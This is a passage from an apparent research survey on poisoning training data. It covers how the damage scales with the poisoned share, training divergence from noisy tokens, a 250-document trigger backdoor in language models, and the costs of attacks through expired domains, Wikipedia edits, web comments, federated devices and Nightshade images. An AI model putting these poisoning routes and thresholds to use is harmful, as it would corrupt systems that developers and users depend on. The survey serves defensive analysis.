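| Training tokens | Clean loss | 10% of samples corrupted | 25% corrupted | 50% corrupted | 50% missing (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 0.058 | 0.132 | 0.298 | 0.31 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 0.017 | 0.054 | 0.129 | 0.12 |
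| 10 billion | 3.58 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.05 |

Clean text strongly diluted the effect of the corruption. The loss rose by 0.298 nats for a model trained on 100 million tokens, 50 million of them in corrupted samples, but by only 0.017 nats for one trained on a billion tokens, 100 million of them in corrupted samples. The second model was trained on twice as much corrupted text but 18 times as much clean text, and its loss rose about a seventeenth as much.

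Damage also fell when the corrupted share stayed constant, but more slowly. With half the samples corrupted, the first tenfold increase in data reduced the damage by a factor of 2.3 and the next by a factor of 1.5. The fitted law predicts a factor of 2.5 each time.

At 10 billion tokens, the corrupted samples seem to have done some harm beyond reducing the amount of clean text. The loss rose by 0.087 nats, compared with the 0.05 expected from halving the clean text. The formula could underestimate the effect of halving, but the true figure is probably not above 0.073. That would be the increase if the clean loss fell in a straight line between 1 and 10 billion tokens on a logarithmic scale. Learning curves normally flatten, so the last doubling of the data should reduce the loss by less than that.

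The damage curve also became steeper as the data grew. Between 10% and 50% corruption, the rise in loss corresponds to an exponent of about 1.0 with 100 million tokens, 1.3 with 1 billion and 1.4 with 10 billion. These exponents are rough because the damage at 10% was so small, but the trend matches what Halder and colleagues found for their larger models as training went on.

The constants come from one small model for each task, so the experiments do not test how the damage from corruption depends on model size. The constants also depend on sensible training settings. The fitted γ stayed near 0.39 at two ordinary learning rates, but fell to 0.04 when the rate was too low for the model to learn much and to 0.18 when it was high enough to make training unstable.

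### When a constant share leaves a floor

In these experiments, corrupted samples were easy to recognise because half of their tokens were random. A model that couldn't recognise them would have to assign about a quarter of its probability to random tokens in every text, which would raise its loss on clean text by about 0.29 nats (−ln 0.75), however much data it had. The measured rise was only 0.13 nats with 1 billion tokens and 0.09 with 10 billion, so the model must have learned to treat clean and corrupted text differently. It could not have done this if the same number of random tokens had been spread evenly over all the documents, and more data would then have helped much less.

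Text generated by another model is harder to tell from ordinary text, and its errors may all be biased in the same direction. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) proved for a regression setting that even a small constant share of synthetic data, such as 1%, can stop a larger training set from improving the model.

Estimating an average shows how this happens. Suppose that clean values vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 1, while a share *p* of the data comes from a source whose average is too high by *b*. With *n* examples, the expected squared error is approximately:

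squared error ≈ 1/*n* + (*pb*)²

The random errors cancel as *n* grows, but the bias remains and sets a floor on the error. With *p* = 1% and *b* = 1, the floor is 0.0001. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 examples reduces the error from 0.0011 to 0.0002, but increasing it from 100,000 to a million reduces the error only from 0.00011 to 0.000101. The floor is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, as in the quadratic law for smooth losses, so when the share is small and constant, the error can already be small by the time more data stops helping.

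The law in *Scaling Laws Revisited* has no such floor, so for any constant *Q* the damage from corruption shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. The two results can both be right, because random token swaps don't push a model towards any particular wrong answer, whereas a biased source pushes it towards the same one every time. Image classifiers showed the same contrast between scattered and consistent label errors. The slower improvement at 10 billion tokens could also be the beginning of a floor, but three training set sizes are too few to tell.

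If the number of synthetic examples is fixed, *p* falls as clean data are added, and the floor falls with it.

### Training runs that fail

A curve of average loss may not show a more serious kind of damage, in which training breaks down and the model stops improving. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on clean text with random tokens added. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous best for at least 600 consecutive steps. Each run lasted up to 20,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens.

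Whether a run diverged depended partly on chance. For example, when the researchers trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model four times with 15% noise, changing only the random seed, two of the runs diverged. They therefore ran each setting with 20 seeds. The table gives some of their results, with noise as a share of all tokens.

| Model | Noise | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 0% | none |
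| 540 million parameters, 10 layers | 30% | 0 of 20 |
| 540 million parameters, 10 layers | 70% | 20 of 20 |
| 2.5 billion parameters, 35 layers | 5% | 3 of 20 |

Larger models diverged more often at the same noise level, mainly because they had more layers. Making the layers wider had little effect, even when it brought the model to 3.4 billion parameters.

Failures also depended on the type of noise. With 55% noise, random tokens drawn from a set of five caused far more failures than tokens drawn from the full vocabulary of 200,000. Whether the five tokens were common or rare in ordinary text made almost no difference. Inserting noise between clean tokens caused more failures than overwriting clean tokens with it, even though overwriting destroys more of the original text, so lost data cannot explain the failures.

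These results may explain why earlier work by Ru and colleagues (2025) found only modest increases in loss and no divergence. According to Zhang and colleagues, that study used the least dangerous kind of noise, drawn from the whole vocabulary. The random swaps in *Scaling Laws Revisited* also came from a full vocabulary, and they overwrote clean tokens.

The failures seem to involve attention, the mechanism that scores each earlier token to set how much weight it gets. Very high scores make the model put nearly all the weight on a single token, which destabilises training. In the noisy settings where some runs diverged, the highest scores exceeded about 1,800 early in training. A learning rate that is too high can also cause divergence, but in that case the scores exceeded about 4,000. This difference could help a developer tell whether a failed run needs cleaner data or a lower learning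 rate.

QK-layernorm, which normalises the quantities the model uses to calculate its attention scores, prevented every failure in the 540-million-parameter model, even with 70% noise. The risk of failure therefore depends on the model's design as well as the data. Even with QK-layernorm, however, training on clean text gave the lowest loss.

Among the runs that did not diverge, the loss on clean tokens rose steadily with the noise level. This trend excludes the failed runs, whose share rose from zero to 100%. For a developer who can afford only one large run, a 15% chance of failure may matter more than a small increase in average loss.

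All the runs had the same maximum length, so they do not show whether a larger training set would reduce the risk from a fixed number of noisy tokens. A lower noise share reduced the failure rate at every model size, which suggests that adding clean text should help. But developers tend to build deeper models as they collect more text, and greater depth raises the failure rate. The runs also lasted at most 20,000 steps, so they do not rule out failures after that point.

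### A trigger planted by 250 documents

Dilution gives much less protection against a planted trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents. Clean text could not easily correct the behaviour because it never contained the trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, perhaps because it changed parameters that the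 triggered behaviour also used.

The 250-document result does not show that a few documents can lower a model's general accuracy. The attack was meant to change behaviour only when the trigger was present, and the models still wrote coherent text without it. Souly and colleagues also planted a different backdoor during fine-tuning, and the poisoned model scored about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without poison. To raise perplexity on ordinary text, an attacker has to change predictions that billions of clean tokens reinforce. If damage were equal to the poison fraction (*C* = 1 and *a* = 1 in the power law), the 250 documents would raise the largest model's perplexity by 0.00016%, far too little to notice.

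## How large a share of training data an attacker can control

In experiments so far, researchers have usually set the poison budget at 3% of the clean data or more. For web-scale training sets, most estimates of the share a single attacker could control are far below that. The share can be much higher when the relevant data are scarce, as with pictures of one rare subject or the examples in a small fine-tuning set.

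### Image datasets made of links

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. A picture can change after the dataset's maintainers index it. For example, if a web domain's registration lapses, whoever buys the domain can choose what appears at its addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how many pictures in popular datasets were on expired domains and how much those domains would cost.

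A buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of each priced dataset for $60 a year. That is roughly 40,000 images in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought. The percentages are lower limits, and the last column multiplies them by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset and year | Images | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Pictures for $1,000 |
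|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces), 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub (faces), 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| CC-3M, 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M, 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M, 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M, 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en, 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

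At these prices, a given budget buys neither a fixed number of images nor a fixed fraction of a dataset. LAION-2B-en has about 39,000 times as many images as PubFig. The same money bought about 1,200 times as many images in LAION-2B-en as in PubFig, but only about a thirtieth of the share. Part of the difference in share comes from age, since more domains have expired in older datasets.

Even with unlimited money, an attacker could have bought only the share of the data on expired domains, which was 0.29% for LAION-2B-en. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack lowered accuracy by 13.7 points at a 3% ratio. If damage grew linearly up to that point, a 0.05% share would lower accuracy by about 0.2 points. The true figure could be higher, because nobody measured the CIFAR-10 curve below 3%, or lower, because that attacker knew the model and could use pixel values outside the normal range.

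Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had poisoned a dataset this way. After their warning, the maintainers of six of the datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Developers can use the hashes to reject altered images, but most alterations are harmless, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A strict check would discard 1.8 million images to exclude the 0.08% that an attacker could buy for $1,000. Losing that many clean images would probably reduce overall accuracy more than the poison would.

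### Edits to Wikipedia

Developers usually take Wikipedia's text from copies that the site publishes at regular intervals. Editors remove most vandalism, but it stays in any copy made before they remove it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from the site's edit history that well-timed edits could have put malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

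No articles were edited to produce the 6.5% estimate, which assumes an attacker who tries to change every article once. Rate limits on editing and blocks on abusive accounts would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. An attacker who tried repeatedly to change a few articles could succeed more often on those.

The effect on a model also depends on how much of its training data comes from Wikipedia. That share has fallen as training sets have grown. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later collection of text. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supplied 0.04% of the tokens in the main training stage of a recent open model, described in *Olmo 3* (2025).

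Some developers then add a shorter stage, called midtraining, that uses more carefully selected text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a 50-billion-token midtraining mix in which the same two sites made up 7.1%. The table shows the poisoned share of each training set if 6.5% of this encyclopedic text were poisoned.

| Training set | Share from Wikipedia | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75% | 4.9% |
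| OLMo 2, midtraining | 7.1% | 0.46% |
| The Pile | 1.5% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 0.04% | 0.003% |

These figures assume the attacker replaces whole articles. Adding one bad sentence to each would produce a much smaller share. For the same edits, though, the share of the midtraining mix would still be well over 100 times the share of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The larger OLMo 2 midtraining mix, with 300 billion tokens, also repeated the encyclopedic text four times, so the model would have trained on any bad edit four times.

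According to Carlini and colleagues, waiting a day instead of five minutes before releasing each copy would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much vandalism.

### Public comments on web pages

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, and some of these have public comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They inserted comments into stored copies of pages, so they did not alter any real website. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

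1. Of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comments.
2. When software extracted the text from those pages, the planted comment survived 71.9% of the time.
3. Of the pages that still contained the comment, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality.

The product, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, is 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Graf and colleagues compare this with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. They conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contains.

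The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach a training set, whereas the 0.067% is a share of documents left after filtering and deduplication. The Olmo 3 figures allow a rough conversion. Its developers started with 252.6 billion web documents, and the first filters kept 38.8 billion, or 15.4%. A later selection by quality and topic kept about a third of the deduplicated documents. Graf and colleagues' quality filter kept 47% of pages with comments, so the table uses both rates.

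| Stage | All pages | Pages with a planted comment |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled | 100,000 | 3,400 |
| After text extraction | 100,000 | 2,445 |
| After filters for format and language | 15,400 | 284 |
| After selection for quality | 5,000 to 7,200 | 134 |

Planted comments would therefore appear on about 2% to 3% of the surviving pages, if deduplication removes the same share of both groups. That is roughly 30 to 40 times Wikipedia's share of documents.

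However, a comment is only a small part of a page. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the average web document in Olmo 3's pool has about 840 tokens. The attacker's share of the tokens would be between 0.1% and 0.2%. The two corrections nearly cancel, so 0.13% is still a reasonable estimate.

This estimate is also close to an upper limit, because it assumes the attacker comments on every page that has a comment section. In another count, 84,429 of 372,883 such pages, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. Restricting the attack to those pages would reduce the token share to about 0.03%. Some of these sites probably have protections against automated posting that the researchers could not detect from stored pages.

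An attacker would need about 3.6 billion surviving comments to make up 3% of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion training tokens. That is more than one comment for every web document in the final mix. Planting a trigger takes far less poisoned data, since 250 documents were enough in the experiments described earlier.

### How data preparation changes the share

Developers remove duplicates before training, so a poisoned page posted at a thousand addresses would normally count once. For Olmo 3, deleting exact copies reduced the web documents from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion. Removing duplicates can also increase the attacker's share, because it shrinks the clean data. If all the poisoned documents differ from one another and two thirds of the clean ones are duplicates, the attacker's share roughly triples.

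A filter lowers the share only if it removes poison at a higher rate than clean text. In the comment experiments, pages with planted comments passed the filters slightly less often than pages with their original comments (5.5% against 7.2%). Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose. When Graf and colleagues tested this, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, but fluent claims that one company was better than another survived in 65%. Rewriting therefore removes random text, which can damage a model's general performance, much more often than it removes a plausible falsehood about one subject.

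The choice of sources can raise the attacker's share again. *Olmo 3* describes how its developers trained many small models to find a good mixture and then repeated the most useful data. Web pages about mathematics made up 0.37% of the available tokens but 2.56% of those used in training, a sevenfold increase. General web pages fell from 87% to 76%. A poisoned passage on a mathematics page would have about eight times as much weight in training as one of the same length on a general web page.

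An attacker whose text appears on many web pages may still control none of the training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million automated advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no advertising text in any of them, because browsers load the advertisements separately from the page.

### Campaigns against AI models

A large group of people could contribute more poison than a single attacker, and two campaigns in 2026 set out to do this. In January, a project called Poison Fountain began offering website owners corrupted data to hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers. The data consist of computer code with logic errors and other bugs, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). The project says it wants to damage AI systems and promises a practically endless supply of poison.

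The share of training data an attacker controls depends on how many websites take part, how much of their material the crawlers collect and how much survives filtering, so an endless supply of poisoned material can still be a small share. Landymore gives no figures for these factors and no measured effect on a trained model. The share also depends on where developers collect their data. Olmo 3's code collection came from the software-hosting site GitHub, so buggy code on other websites would not have entered it.

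The other campaign is a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI, which had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success was a false story that President Trump had died of rabies, which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated for a time. Search summaries usually draw on pages retrieved when the user asks a question, so a false page can change the answer without affecting any model's training. The mistake also concerned one news story, not the system's general accuracy.

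If each of the 46,000 followers wrote 100 posts of 100 words, and all the posts reached a training set the size of Olmo 3's, they would add about 600 million tokens, or 0.01% of the total. Reddit told AdNews that it had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments with its recent detection tools, but had taken no action against the group because the group's posts were clearly satire.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, also from August 2026, describes the movement's goal as making future AI systems less useful. None of the three articles reports a test of whether a trained model had become less accurate.

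### Phones that train a shared model

In federated learning, many devices train a model together without sending their data to a central server. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns an update, the resulting change in the parameters. The server averages the updates and sends out the new model. An attacker can poison the data on some devices or, with deeper access, replace their updates.

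Earlier studies of indiscriminate attacks assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the devices. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that this is unrealistic for large consumer systems. For an app with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones, which would cost more than $6 billion at the paper's price of about $25 per device.

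They estimate that an attacker can in practice control at most 0.1% of devices to send poisoned data, or 0.01% to send poisoned updates. They based these limits on published surveys and discussions with experts, not measurements. The table gives the model's accuracy at those limits when the server simply averages the updates.

| Task | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of devices | Poisoned updates, 0.01% of devices |
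|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |

The figures for handwritten characters are uncertain because another part of the paper gives losses of about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for poisoned updates. When the server limited the size of each update, no attack within the practical limits lowered accuracy by more than 1 point on any of the three tasks.

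An attacker who controls a small share of devices can control a much larger share of the data. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 devices and gave one of them (0.1%) 50,000 mislabelled examples, about as many as all the clean images on the other devices combined. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. The server picked at most 50 devices for each round of training, so the poisoned device took part in at most about one round in 20, and its update counted as one device's regardless of how much data it held. Limiting each contributor's influence can therefore protect a model even when a large share of the data is poisoned.

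Some federations consist of 2 to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, so each organisation makes up at least 1% of the membership. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker would take over a whole organisation. They studied the more plausible case, in which the organisations' customers supply bad data, and found the attack completely ineffective.

### Rare subjects and small training sets

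*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) studied attacks on single subjects in text-to-image generators. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, the word "dog" appeared in about 0.1% of captions. More than 92% of the nouns counted each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of captions, or 240,000 images.

Researchers trained an image generator from scratch on a million captioned images, in which an average subject had 2,260 related pictures. Adding 500 pictures of something else, mislabeled with a subject's name, made the model draw that subject wrongly 82% of the time, according to human judges. Those 500 pictures were 0.05% of the training set, but they equaled about 22% of the number of clean pictures related to an average subject.

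The Nightshade method needs fewer poisons. It slightly changes real pictures so that they resemble something else to the model. On average, an attack succeeded when the poisons numbered 2% of the clean pictures related to the subject, or about 45 poisons for an average subject. The number needed grew in proportion to those clean pictures. At 2%, a subject with 240,000 clean pictures would take 4,800 poisons. Adding clean pictures therefore dilutes the poison for rare subjects too, but only if the pictures show the same or related subjects.

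An attacker's share can also be measured against only the clean data in the latest round of training. Shan and colleagues updated existing generators with 100,000 new images. The models had already learned from an average of 986,000 pictures related to each subject, yet about 100 poisons were often enough to corrupt a model's images of one subject. If "dog" appears in 0.1% of captions, only about 100 of the new images would mention it, roughly as many as the poisons. Later training on clean images repaired the damage slowly. In one test with 500 poisons, the model still drew the subject wrongly 84% of the time after training on 200,000 more clean images.

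Attacking one subject did little to the rest of the model. After an attack with 100 poisons, the generator failed on distantly related subjects 5% of the time, no more than expected without poison. To cause general damage, the researchers attacked many subjects together, with 100 poisons each. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. Prompt match measures how well the pictures fit their descriptions, and the last column is a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better.

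| Subjects attacked | Poisons | Share of the update data | Prompt match | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 20% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 33% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise, for comparison | – | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

The first 10,000 poisons lowered prompt match nearly halfway from the clean model's level to that of random noise. The next 40,000 lowered it most of the remaining way, so each added poison again did less damage on average. Similar damage to the model trained from scratch on a million images also took about 500 attacked subjects, or 50,000 poisons, which made up 4.8% of its training data.

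If the required share stayed at 4.8%, an attacker would need more than 100 million poisons to ruin a generator trained on a collection the size of LAION-2B-en, though nobody has tested whether the share stays constant at that size. These results therefore do not show that a few hundred pictures can ruin a large generator. Filtering might raise the number further. In one test, filtering out the images with the highest loss removed 47% of the poisons and 10% of the clean images, which would reduce the poisons' share by about 40%.

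Fine-tuning sets are often small enough for one person to control most of the data. Some users adapt an image generator to an artist's style with only 10 to 20 of the artist's pictures, so an artist who has altered every picture they published may control the whole set. If a fine-tuning set has 5,000 clean examples collected from many people, an attacker needs only 150 poisons to reach a 3% ratio.

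### Fractions, counts and costs

Researchers disagree about whether to measure an attacker's poison budget as a share of the training data, a number of examples or a sum of money. Using a share makes it easier to compare experiments on datasets of different sizes.

Expressing the poison budget as a fraction also suits worst-case guarantees. The error floor in learning theory depends on the poison fraction, and a defence that tolerates 5% poison does so however much the attacker paid. A developer who relies on such a guarantee doesn't have to predict an attacker's costs or motives. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that earlier studies used high percentages to analyse the worst case, but argue that the conclusions do not apply to deployed systems.

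Another reason to express the poison budget as a fraction of the training set is that the number of bad contributors can grow with the web. A larger crawl includes more spam, careless captions and machine-written text, so the share of bad data may stay roughly constant even if no individual produces more. Deliberate campaigns can grow too. Shan and colleagues report that people downloaded the Nightshade software 250,000 times in its first five days. If each download led to 100 altered pictures online, the total would be 25 million, or about 1% of the size of LAION-2B-en. Nobody has measured how many altered pictures exist or how many have entered training sets.

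One reason to state poison budgets as counts and costs is that the same percentage can mean very different numbers of images. One per cent of a small benchmark is a few hundred images, but 1% of LAION-2B-en is 23 million. An attacker has to pay for each additional domain or device, or spend time on each additional post. Shejwalkar and colleagues also point out that someone able to control a huge number of phones could profit more from stealing passwords or committing bank fraud than from making a shared model slightly worse.

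An experiment that assumes a fixed poisoned fraction also cannot measure how much a developer gains by diluting the poison with more clean data while the attacker's resources stay the same.

A single attacker's poison budget is probably best set in money, because measured prices can then convert it into both a number of poisoned examples and a share of the dataset. For example, the $1,000 budget for expired domains bought more pictures in the largest datasets, but a smaller share of the data. A fixed fraction fits spam and labelling errors better, since they come from many people and tend to increase with the amount of data collected.

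### Plausible shares and tested shares

The table compares the share of training data an attacker could plausibly control with the share researchers have tested. For image classifiers, the tested share is the 3% ratio used on CIFAR-10, or 2.9% of all training images. For text, it is 5% random tokens, the low end of the pretraining experiments. The gap is the tested share divided by the plausible one. It isn't a measure of safety, because damage may not shrink in proportion to the share. The figures for expired domains predate the use of hashes, and those for Wikipedia assume that the attacker replaces whole articles.

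| Setting | Plausible share | Share tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-caption datasets, $1,000 spent on domains | 0.01% to 0.12% of images | 2.9% | 24 to 290 times |
| Image generator trained from scratch, damage to all subjects, same budget | 0.01% to 0.12% of images | 4.8% | 40 to 480 times |
| Web text, comments on every page that needs no account | about 0.03% of tokens | 5% | about 170 times |
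| Wikipedia edits, Olmo 3 pretraining | 0.003% of tokens | 5% | about 1,700 times |
| Wikipedia edits, BERT | up to 4.9% of words | 5% | almost none |
| Federated learning on phones, poisoned data | 0.1% of devices | 20% to 50% in earlier studies | 200 to 500 times |
| One subject with about 2,000 clean pictures | 2% of that number, or about 45 pictures | 2% | none |
| Fine-tuning on one artist's pictures | up to 100% | 100%, in the perturbed-image experiments | none |
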